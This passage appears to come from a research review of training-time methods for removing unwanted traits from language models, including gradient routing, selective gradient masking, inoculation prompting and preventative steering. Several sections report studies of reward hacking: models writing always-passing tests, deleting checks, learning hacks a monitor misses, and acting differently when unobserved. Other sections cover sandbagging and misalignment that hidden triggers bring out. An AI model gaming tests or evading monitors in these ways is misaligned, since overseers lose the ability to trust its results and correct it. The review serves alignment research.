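Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Training on the labelled examples gives the new neurons features that are useful for the whole topic. These neurons also stay active on unlabelled examples and help to predict them. This reduces the prediction error, so the other weights are less likely to learn the same features.

This is close to the gradient argument for inoculation adapters, except that the removable neurons are not frozen, so they also learn part of whatever remains to be learned. Early in training, the removable neurons have not yet learned the topic, so unlabelled examples should have more effect on the weights the developer will keep.

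Results from DEMix, a comparison method, support this explanation. DEMix gave the labelled forest stories their own module in each layer and used a different module for all other text. The forest module was therefore inactive on unlabelled forest stories and couldn't learn from them. When some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest module improved the model's predictions on forest stories. The other module had learned from the unlabelled forest stories as well as from the much larger collection of other stories.

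Absorption can also extend to material the developer has not labelled. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activations. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the removable neurons at first harmed the model's performance on general text more than on biology text, so they repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They then retrained it on two biology documents to see how much it would recover. Its loss on similar biology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for general text. With the 20 routed words excluded, the increase on biology text was still 0.171, so the model had lost more than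 the ability to predict those words.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) provides the closest direct comparison between removable weights and data filtering. Its method, selective gradient masking, removes knowledge during pretraining, not a behavioural trait acquired in fine-tuning. The experiments measure knowledge only by how well the model predicts text.

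The developer reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and divides the data into three groups:

| Data | Weights active in the forward pass | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as unwanted | All | Removable weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as clean | Kept weights only | Kept weights only |

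The developer trains the model on clean data with the removable weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

The earlier version of gradient routing blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients that reached other parts of the network. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for the protected weights. In a test on Wikipedia, a model trained with the earlier method finished with losses similar to those a filtered model reached after only 20% of its training.

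#### How much leaks from unlabelled data

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. To measure how much Spanish reached the kept weights, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same loss on Spanish text:

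leakage = Spanish tokens that an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The final model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the examples it misses train the model normally.

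In the largest of these models, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the bad data was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but even the largest tested is tiny by current standards.

Shilov and colleagues also checked whether unlabelled Spanish text mainly changes the removable weights. It produced much stronger gradients in those weights than English text did. But the kept weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

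They then varied both kinds of labelling error. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the labels caught every Spanish story, and the difference was particularly large when the labels caught 40–80% of the Spanish. For most combinations of errors, masking also left the model somewhat worse at English, and the loss in English was greatest when the labels were good. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier therefore has little reason to prefer masking.

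#### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An automatic classifier gave each article a single topic label, so articles about medicine or chemistry could still contain a lot of biology.

The researchers compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, the share of training compute that an ordinary model could give up and still match the result. A high penalty is desirable on biology, the subject being removed, but undesirable on everything else.

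| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology, and it kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The 5% figure understates the loss in general ability, because a developer who chooses masking also gives up a gain that filtering provides. The filtered models used the same total compute on less varied data, so they saw more text on other subjects and did better on them than an ordinary model.

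Deleting the removable weights also accounts for only part of the model's weakness in biology. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, so it had never learned the subject well. When the researchers set aside more removable weights and let biology text train some of the shared ones, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version comes closer to storing the knowledge in one place and then removing it, but the model retains more biology than it does with either filter.

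#### Relearning

To test how easily the lost knowledge returns, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all of each model's weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until the model predicted biology as well as one trained on unfiltered data. For comparison, they applied RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the internal representations of a topic in a model that has already been trained.

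| Method | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |
| Strict filter | 350 |

Masking lasted seven times as long as RMU but had no clear advantage over filtering. The masked model also started slightly worse at general text, which might have slowed its relearning, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training that were equally weak at general text. The masked model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, however, so some of the knowledge may have been easy to recover.

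The memory adapters that Grimes and colleagues designed could help when a developer discovers bad documents only after training. The developer can leave a document out even for a single query. This does not help with bad documents that nobody finds.

### Reward hacking with an imperfect monitor

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to a behavioural trait, reward hacking. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to remove. Each adapter is a group of extra neurons, not a low-rank LoRA adapter. During reinforcement learning, a monitor checks each of the model's answers. If the monitor flags a hack, training updates only the removable adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, training updates both.

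The monitor never changes the reward. This matters because a model can learn to avoid a penalty by hacking in ways the monitor can't detect. Cloud and colleagues had already found this in a simple grid game where the model was supposed to reach one kind of square and avoid another. Penalties taught it to avoid the wrong square when its supervisor could see the outcome, and to head for that square when the supervisor couldn't.

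GRAFT changes how much credit the model gets for honest answers. Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem. Two flagged hacks and one honest success each get a reward of 1, and one honest failure gets 0. The usual algorithm subtracts the group average of 0.75 from each reward, so the honest success gets a credit of 0.25 before scaling. GRAFT leaves the flagged hacks out of the average, which falls to 0.5, so the honest success gets 0.5.

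The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that it had used each number only once, or by replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor caught every always-passing test but neither of the other hacks.

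Without a countermeasure, the model hacked most of the time. With a penalty for flagged hacks, it stopped writing tests that always pass but removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of its answers while both adapters were attached. Detaching the removable adapter reduced every kind of hacking to nearly zero. In a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking less and led to lower puzzle scores, though inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT in a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacks.

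Ward and colleagues also trained the kept adapter alone on a separate set of programming problems that offered no opportunity to hack. This prepares it for deployment, much as the clean data does in selective gradient masking. The extra training does not explain the result, because the final model still hacked about 22% of the time when the researchers kept everything else the same but updated both adapters on every answer.

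This experiment is only a limited test of absorption, because the undetectable hacks never became common during training with GRAFT. The model could still earn full reward with the hack that the monitor detected, so training put little pressure on it to learn others. The main benefit here may be that GRAFT does not push the model towards hacks that the monitor misses.

Six smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model test absorption more directly. In one, the model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" when the question was about colours. The monitor recognised all of these except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. With GRAFT, the model did not exploit the monitor in this way in any of the six experiments, and detecting some forms of a hack was enough to suppress the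 others. However, the researchers also penalised flagged hacks when they trained the kept adapter alone, so routing was not the only countermeasure.

In the experiment closest to ordinary fine-tuning, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models solving coding tasks, sometimes by hacking. After training with the supervised version of GRAFT, the model never hacked, even when given prompts designed to elicit hacking. It also solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This experiment resembles a developer's problem more closely than removing Spanish or biology does, but it covers only one dataset and one kind of trait.

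### Stratified inoculation prompting

A developer may find it easier to identify a few clean examples than all the bad ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues designed stratified inoculation prompting for this situation. A classifier selects the clean examples, which get ordinary prompts. All the others, including any the classifier is unsure about, get prompts that request the unwanted trait.

There are four kinds of ordinary prompt. Some are neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and some are irrelevant statements, such as a fact about honey. Others ask for the opposite of the unwanted trait, such as careful financial guidance, and the rest tell the model to reject the request for the unwanted trait. Together they show the model that the wanted trait, unlike the unwanted one, belongs in many contexts.

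The researchers tested the method with six combinations of a model, a wanted trait and an unwanted trait, using about 5,000 examples each time. The clean 5% came to about 250 examples, repeated to fill a quarter of the training run. The researchers also trained models on these 250 examples alone, which is what a strict filter would leave:

| Training data | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
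| 250 clean examples, used once | 0.560 | 0.117 |
| 250 clean examples, repeated to fill the whole run | 0.910 | 0.051 |
| Stratified inoculation prompting | 0.970 | 0.045 |
| About 5,000 different clean examples (clean-data reference) | 1.000 | 0.058 |

The scores are averages under a standard assistant prompt. On both scales, 0 is the level before fine-tuning. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level of the clean-data reference, and for the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after plain fine-tuning on bad examples.

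Using the clean examples only once taught the model little of the wanted trait. Repeating them came fairly close to stratified inoculation prompting on average and left less of the unwanted trait under other kinds of prompt. But repeating them badly damaged the model trained on financial advice, and a validity check rejected 287 of its 600 answers. The bad examples are therefore still useful for teaching the wanted trait, if the developer trains on them under the right prompt.

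Ordinary inoculation prompting on the same data suppressed the unwanted trait less than the stratified version did in all six cases. With medical advice, the average danger score was 73.3 out of 100 after ordinary inoculation prompting. After the stratified version it was 22.9, the same as before fine-tuning. The stratified version's main weakness was in the financial case, where the wanted trait, the use of technical terms, scored 80.1, compared with 87.9 for the ordinary version.

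#### Which labelling errors matter most

Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the division between clean and bad examples. They then measured the unwanted trait from 0 to 100, averaged over prompts that did not ask for it:

| Error rate in the affected group | Bad examples treated as clean | Clean examples treated as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
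| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Treating bad examples as clean does much more harm than treating clean examples as bad, even though it affects fewer examples. At a 5% error rate, about a dozen bad examples entered the clean set. Because they were repeated, they filled 60 of the roughly 5,000 places in the training run, and they raised the score by more than 7 points. The opposite error affected about 187 places and made no clear difference.

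A bad example in the clean set teaches the model to show the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, and the method repeats that example about five times. The opposite error does less harm, because a clean example in the inoculated group still teaches the wanted trait, though under a less useful prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend treating an example as clean only when the classifier is confident, and inoculating the rest. The threshold can be strict because the clean set can be very small. Repetition greatly reduced the unwanted trait even when only 1% of the examples were clean.

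But this rule works only if the classifier tends to be more confident when it is right. The errors in these experiments were random, while a real classifier tends to miss the same subtle examples every time. The classifier that found only 2% of the sandbagging answers, for instance, might confidently put most of the others in the clean set, where they would do the most harm.

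## Residual behaviour on ordinary tests

The simplest way to measure what a removal method leaves behind is to ask the finished model ordinary questions, with no trigger and no further training, and compare its answers with those of the clean-data reference. Riché and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that includes inoculation adapters, covering nine combinations of a model, a wanted trait and an unwanted trait. Other researchers have run similar tests on inoculation prompting, preventative steering and other methods that act during training, but not on inoculation adapters.

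### Clean data and filtered data

The clean-data reference in the nine-setup comparison learns from newly written answers, whereas a filter would put nothing in place of those it removed. Epifano measured how much this matters, using the mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. The experiment selected some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or replaced each with a correct answer to the same question. Every model trained for the same number of steps:

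| Share of bad answers treated | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

With three training runs per condition, the difference at 10% could be chance, but the other two differences are clear. The proportion of bad data can't explain them. Rewriting a quarter of the bad answers produced less misalignment than deleting half of them, even though it left a higher proportion of bad data (37.5% compared with 33%). The correct answers themselves must have helped. They also taught the model the task. On held-out medical questions, the model with a quarter of its bad answers rewritten scored 12.9 points higher, out of 100, than the one with the same answers deleted.

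The clean-data reference, in which every bad answer has a good replacement, therefore marks the best that data cleaning could do.

### The nine setups

Riché and colleagues chose three setups to test general effectiveness, three to look for hidden triggers and three in which a prompt could not elicit the unwanted trait:

| Chosen to test | Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
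| Effectiveness | Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Effectiveness | Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| Effectiveness | OLMo-2-32B | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Hidden triggers | Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capital letters |
| Hidden triggers | Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
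| Hidden triggers | Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Traits that prompts cannot elicit | Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Traits that prompts cannot elicit | Qwen2.5-7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Traits that prompts cannot elicit | Gemma-2-27B (base model) | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

The task data consisted of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, apart from the 50,000 for the cipher.

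#### Questions and scoring

For the four setups with emergent misalignment, the researchers asked 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance for their own study. They sampled ten answers to each, or 480 per model. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and, separately, for harmfulness. The misalignment rate was the share of coherent answers (those scoring above 50 for coherence) that scored above 70 for harmfulness. The rate therefore measures how often a model is clearly harmful and misses milder harm, such as an answer with a harmfulness of 60.

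The other five setups used 200 user messages as test questions. Most came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers rewrote some to bring out a trait, for instance by adding a mistaken opinion to test for sycophancy. The score was usually the trait's average strength according to the judge, not a rate.

Every test used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". That choice matters because *Conditional misalignment* found that some harmless-looking system prompts make inoculated models misbehave more often.

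To average over such different traits, Riché and colleagues rescaled both scores within each setup:

wanted = (w − w₀) / (w_clean − w₀)

unwanted = (u − u₀) / (u_plain − u₀)

Here w and u are a method's raw scores for the wanted and unwanted traits, and w₀ and u₀ are the scores before fine-tuning. The clean-data reference's score for the wanted trait is w_clean, and plain fine-tuning's score for the unwanted trait is u_plain. The second quantity equals 1 minus the suppression strength.

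The clean-data reference scores 1 on the wanted trait by definition, but its score on the unwanted trait is measured and can differ from 0.

The researchers also clipped scores to between 0 and 1. If a method makes the unwanted trait worse than plain fine-tuning does, it therefore looks no worse, and the averages can hide the failure.

#### The methods

The comparison included the plain, gated and complementary-gated inoculation adapters and four other methods. Two of those four, inoculation prompting and preventative steering, also supply the unwanted trait during training.

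Concept ablation does the opposite. It removes the directions that represent the trait from the model's activations while the model trains:

h becomes h − QQᵀh

where h is the activation vector at one layer and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from a bad persona during training made it more misaligned afterwards. Concept ablation has a safeguard against this, because the projection also blocks the part of the gradient that runs back through h along the removed directions. In the original method, the directions come from a model fine-tuned on the task data. Riché and colleagues took them from the inoculation adapter instead, so that both methods would draw on the same examples of the trait. Their results may not apply fully to the original version.

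KL regularization penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The researchers calculated the KL term on ordinary instructions that showed neither trait, so the method needs no description of the unwanted trait.

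#### Results

The paper presents most of its results as plots, but its text describes where the methods stand on average:

| Method | Wanted trait | Suppression of the unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inoculation adapter | Less than with prompting or steering | Strong, the most of the three adapters |
| Gated adapter | About the same as with steering | Stronger than steering |
| Complementary-gated adapter | About the same as with plain fine-tuning | About the same as steering |
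| Preventative steering | About the same as with the gated adapter | About the same as the complementary-gated adapter |
| Inoculation prompting | About the same as with the complementary-gated adapter | Weaker than the complementary-gated adapter |

Concept ablation and KL regularization gave worse combinations of the two traits than the adapters did. KL regularization did worst, probably because penalizing changes in ordinary conversation discourages a model from speaking French there as well as from giving reckless advice.

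The three adapters form a Pareto frontier, so a developer who switches between them to improve one trait gets a worse result on the other. The clean-data reference does not have this trade-off, and the plain adapter does worse than the reference on the wanted trait.

Results differed greatly between setups, which the averages don't show. When the task was to learn French from the extreme-sports answers, the plain and gated adapters left less misalignment than inoculation prompting and kept about as much French, without the usual loss of the wanted trait. The complementary-gated adapter did about as well as prompting. By contrast, Africa and Holmes found that an inoculation adapter removed nearly all of the wanted trait in their own extreme-sports experiment.

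#### Uncertainty and the choice of setups

Riché and colleagues say that the confidence intervals for the averages are too wide to support firm conclusions beyond these nine setups, and that the size of the adapters' advantage over the best alternatives is uncertain.

The intervals for single setups are probably too narrow. For emergent misalignment, the calculation treats the 480 answers as independent, although they come from only 48 questions. If all ten answers to a question always agreed, there would be only 48 independent observations, and the intervals should be about three times as wide (√10 ≈ 3.2). The correct width is somewhere between the two. Training also used one fixed random seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

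The choice of setups favours adapters over prompts. A third of the average comes from setups in which inoculation prompting was almost certain to fail. Prompts were also weak in the four setups with emergent misalignment, where both the prompt describing the specific bad advice and the general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", often failed to make the original model misbehave.

The selection of results favours the alternatives to adapters. For those four setups, the researchers tried three prompts and reported the best result for inoculation prompting, and they did the same for steering vectors derived from the prompts. One of the three prompts was the strongest of ten rewordings. For KL regularization, they reported the best of three penalty weights in every setup. For the plain adapter, they reported the first version they trained. This difference in selection makes the adapters'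 results more impressive in those four setups, but selection could do little to improve prompting results where no prompt worked.

### Inoculation prompting and clean data

Two teams introduced inoculation prompting at about the same time, in papers with the same main title. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, compared it with clean data in four settings:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Clean-data reference |
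|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B (base model) | Solving Python problems | Code that passes only the visible test | Correct solutions |
| Llama 3 8B | Rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings when a review mentions ambiance | Reviews without this correlation |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Data in which the model also corrects users |
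| Qwen2-7B (base model) | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | Replies without toxic language |

In the Python setting, every training answer was a hack that returned the value the visible test expected without solving the problem. A model trained on these answers with one of the two best inoculation prompts still solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacks. But only the clean data contained real solutions to learn from. In a summary of the work, they call the model trained without hacks a "skyline", meaning an upper limit rather than a rival method.

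The restaurant reviews are a fairer comparison, because the flawed data also contained genuine ratings. The best prompt there recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false correlation. On the divisor problems, most prompts stating that the user was right reduced sycophancy but also slightly reduced accuracy. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In the Reddit setting, four of the five prompts reduced harassment more than leaving training unchanged and adding a safety instruction at test time.

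A developer may not know whether a dataset contains the unwanted trait, so Wichers and colleagues also tried inoculation prompts on clean data. They found no significant loss of performance on the training tasks, although the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. Preliminary experiments suggested that longer training can weaken the protection the prompts provide.

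#### Predicting how much of a trait remains

Wichers and colleagues propose a simple model of what inoculation leaves behind:

T_after = T₀ + k(T* − T_p)

Before training, a trait has strength T₀ under an ordinary prompt and T_p under the inoculation prompt. Its strength in the training data is T*. Training with the inoculation prompt has to raise the trait only from T_p to T*, and k is the share of this rise that carries over to ordinary prompts.

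Suppose a trait scores 5 out of 100 before training, the training data show it at 80, and k is 1. If the prompt raises the score to 70 (T_p = 70), the trained model scores 5 + (80 − 70) = 15. If the prompt has no effect, T_p is 5 and the trained model scores 80, as it would after plain fine-tuning. A prompt that raises the score to 83 would leave the trained model at 2, below its starting score.

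The same formula applies to the wanted trait, so a prompt that also brings it out will reduce how much of it the model learns. Wichers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. When trained on playful, brief answers with a prompt asking for brevity, the model learned to be playful. When trained on empathetic, playful answers with a prompt asking for playfulness, it failed to learn empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic as well. Across 32 comparisons, k was usually close to 1.

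This probably applies to inoculation adapters too, although the team tested only prompts. If so, an adapter should show the unwanted trait about as strongly as the task data do, and barely show the wanted trait.

#### Emergent misalignment after inoculation

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. They also trained it on control datasets without the offending feature, such as secure code or popular tastes, and these caused no emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases.

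The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because they treat writing insecure code as the task and broad misalignment as the side effect. A developer who wants secure code would see it as a failure to remove the original fault. The prompt described malice in general rather than insecure code, which may be why the models kept writing it.

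Across Dymkiewicz and colleagues' three setups with harmful advice, stratified inoculation prompting gave a lower average rate of emergent misalignment than full clean data. This is the most favourable result for any of these methods, but the method uses prompts and had a set of clean examples to work with.

### Comparing defences during training

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report exact rates for a clean-data reference and several defences. They consider companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, where the company controls the training but doesn't choose the data.

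They used four datasets of 6,000 subtly harmful answers each, on coding, law, medicine and security, together with harmless versions that served as clean data. Besides inoculation prompting, preventative steering and KL regularization, they tested adding harmless examples equal to 5% of the data. One version picked these examples at random. Another picked those with the highest score

s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)

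where L_good is the original model's loss on an example, L_bad is the average loss of several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. A high score means that misaligned models find the example much less likely than the original model does, so training on it should counteract misalignment. The researchers trained these misaligned models on the other datasets, never on the one under test, and left out examples in which the model refuses a request.

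The test used Betley and colleagues' eight main questions in three formats each, and an answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence above 50. These are the rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Clean-data reference | 1.34% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
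| Plain fine-tuning | 4.01% | 25.29% | 19.75% | 26.25% |
| KL regularization | 0.38% | 2.21% | 1.58% | 2.04% |
| Preventative steering | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.17% | 1.75% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92% | 16.46% | 9.75% | 17.88% |
| Harmless examples, random | 0.58% | 2.33% | 4.42% | 1.38% |
| Harmless examples, selected | 0.30% | 0.79% | 1.48% | 1.26% |

No method matched clean data on the three kinds of advice, but preventative steering and the selected examples came within two percentage points of it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking of these two is uncertain. Inoculation prompting left more than half of the misalignment on legal and security advice.

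On code, most methods scored better than the clean-data reference. The secure-code model also gave incoherent answers about 11% of the time, compared with 1% before fine-tuning, so training only on code seems to harm ordinary conversation. Data cleaning can at best match the clean-data reference, but a method that also protects the model's other behaviour can do better.

The same models gave a different picture on 30 held-out questions from the subject of their training. The table again shows the share of misaligned answers:

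| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-data reference | 14.64% | 0.43% | 0.23% | 0.27% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 51.60% | 22.73% | 51.73% | 16.83% |
| KL regularization | 25.69% | 8.73% | 35.77% | 6.57% |
| Preventative steering | 51.28% | 3.93% | 29.67% | 6.17% |
| Inoculation prompting | 53.17% | 18.07% | 52.47% | 14.67% |
| Harmless examples, selected | 52.80% | 21.73% | 52.35% | 18.23% |

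Kaczér and colleagues want these numbers to stay high, as evidence that customers can still teach the model what they choose, and they rate the selected harmless examples the best method overall. For a developer who wants to remove bad medical advice, the same numbers measure the residual behaviour. The selected examples did nothing to reduce it on medical questions, and even preventative steering left a rate of about 30%, compared with 0.23% for clean data. A low rate of emergent misalignment does not show that the model has stopped giving the bad advice in its training data.

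Riché and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by choosing wanted traits, such as French, that are separate from the harm and should appear on every subject. This choice also helps explain why KL regularization does well in one study and badly in the other. It restrains the spread of any new behaviour, which looks like a strength when misalignment is the only behaviour that spreads. In a test that changed the meaning of the arithmetic signs, KL regularization, here calculated on the task data, prevented Qwen2.5-7B from learning the new rules at all. Plain fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy, and the other methods did about as well.

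### Preventative steering and inoculation prompting

Preventative steering suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than inoculation prompting in both studies. On average over the nine setups, it also lost somewhat more of the wanted trait. The gap in suppression depends on the model. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated their experiments with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, inoculation prompting cut misalignment from 40.83% to 4.50% on legal advice and from 40.83% to 6.25% on security advice, a much larger reduction than in the 7B model. Preventative steering still did better, with 0.58% and 1.21%. A larger model may respond more strongly to an instruction to be evil, which would leave it less to learn during training.

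The order reversed in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, which contained nothing harmful, to see whether each defence interfered with learning:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 90.7% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With preventative steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
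| With preventative steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |

In supervised fine-tuning, the data already contains the correct answers, and the steering vector only changes the probability the model assigns to them. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the answers itself while the vector pushes it towards malice. If few of those answers are correct, training has little to reinforce. A frozen inoculation adapter might cause the same problem if it stayed attached while the model wrote its answers.

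Inoculation prompting has also worked in a large reinforcement learning run. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that their models still learned to hack in Anthropic's coding environments, but that inoculation prompting reduced the resulting misalignment by 75–90%.

### Inoculation after curated pretraining

Developers can also try to prevent misalignment earlier, by choosing pretraining text that teaches the model good behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests whether inoculation prompting still works on models pretrained this way. The experiments used three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two pretrained on curated data and one on unfiltered data.

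Without inoculation, fine-tuning gave misalignment rates of 6.6–7.3% in all three models. A strong inoculation prompt reduced them to 0.2–0.3%. Some of this reduction remained even when the prompt was included at test time, which suggests that the models had not simply learned to misbehave only when it was present.

An equivalence test found that inoculation had the same effect on curated and unfiltered models to within 3 percentage points. That margin is wide for a total effect of only six or seven points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference at the weaker prompt strengths. Such a difference is unlikely with the strong prompt, where the final rates were nearly identical. Rates without inoculation were also similar, which suggests that curating the pretraining data did little by itself to prevent misalignment in this experiment.

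## Residual behaviour that appears only with a trigger

A model can pass every ordinary test and still have the unwanted trait if the trait appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature. Users can include this feature by accident, for instance by asking for an answer in a code format.

### How a trait becomes conditional

Bad examples often have something in common besides the trait. They may all be about coding, or all have the same system prompt. A model can fit them by showing the trait everywhere or by showing it only where that feature is present. A simple model separates the two:

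log-odds of the trait = a + bf

Here f is 1 if the prompt has the feature and 0 otherwise, a is the general tendency, and b is the extra tendency that comes with the feature.

Suppose the log-odds of the trait are a without the feature and a + b with it. If a starts at −4 and b at 0, the trait appears about 2% of the time. All the bad examples have the feature, so training on them alone raises a and b equally. If each rises by 2, the trait appears 12% of the time without the feature and 50% of the time with it. If the data also include good examples without the feature, these bring a back down to −4, and b rises to 4 to fit the bad examples equally well. The trait still appears 50% of the time with the feature, but only 2% of the time without it. Ordinary questions lack the feature, so testing with them measures only a.

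Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar explanation in *Conditional misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on bad data has an unconditional and a conditional effect, and common countermeasures mainly reduce the unconditional one. GPT-4o shows both effects after plain fine-tuning on insecure code. It gives misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and to 65% when the prompts evoke coding. With the trigger present, the misbehaviour is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment and includes harmful advice and deception on subjects unrelated to code.

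### Diluted data and later training on good data

Dubiński and colleagues first tested dilution, in which a developer mixes bad data with good data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions. When a reference to the sea or fishing was added, it gave misaligned answers to three of the questions between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. Dilution hid the trait less completely in GPT-4.1, which also gave misaligned answers to some of the usual questions.

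Next they mixed insecure code with harmless chat conversations, which have a completely different form. They asked the same questions with and without a system prompt that required answers in a code format:

| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

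Reducing the share of bad data from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's behaviour when the trigger was present. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. Other coding contexts, even a note that the user was a programmer, also raised the rate of misalignment. On some questions, models trained on a moderate share of bad data misbehaved more than models trained on a larger share.

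DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern after training on a mixture of chat and bad security advice, so the effect does not depend on code or on OpenAI's models. The trigger in this case was a request for a beginner-level explanation.

Later fine-tuning on good data left much less of the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the code-format prompt, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without the prompt. The original model's rate was 0%. Most of the remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a less reassuring result in a realistic training run, where models had learned to reward hack. Safety training on chat removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

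### Consequences for data filtering

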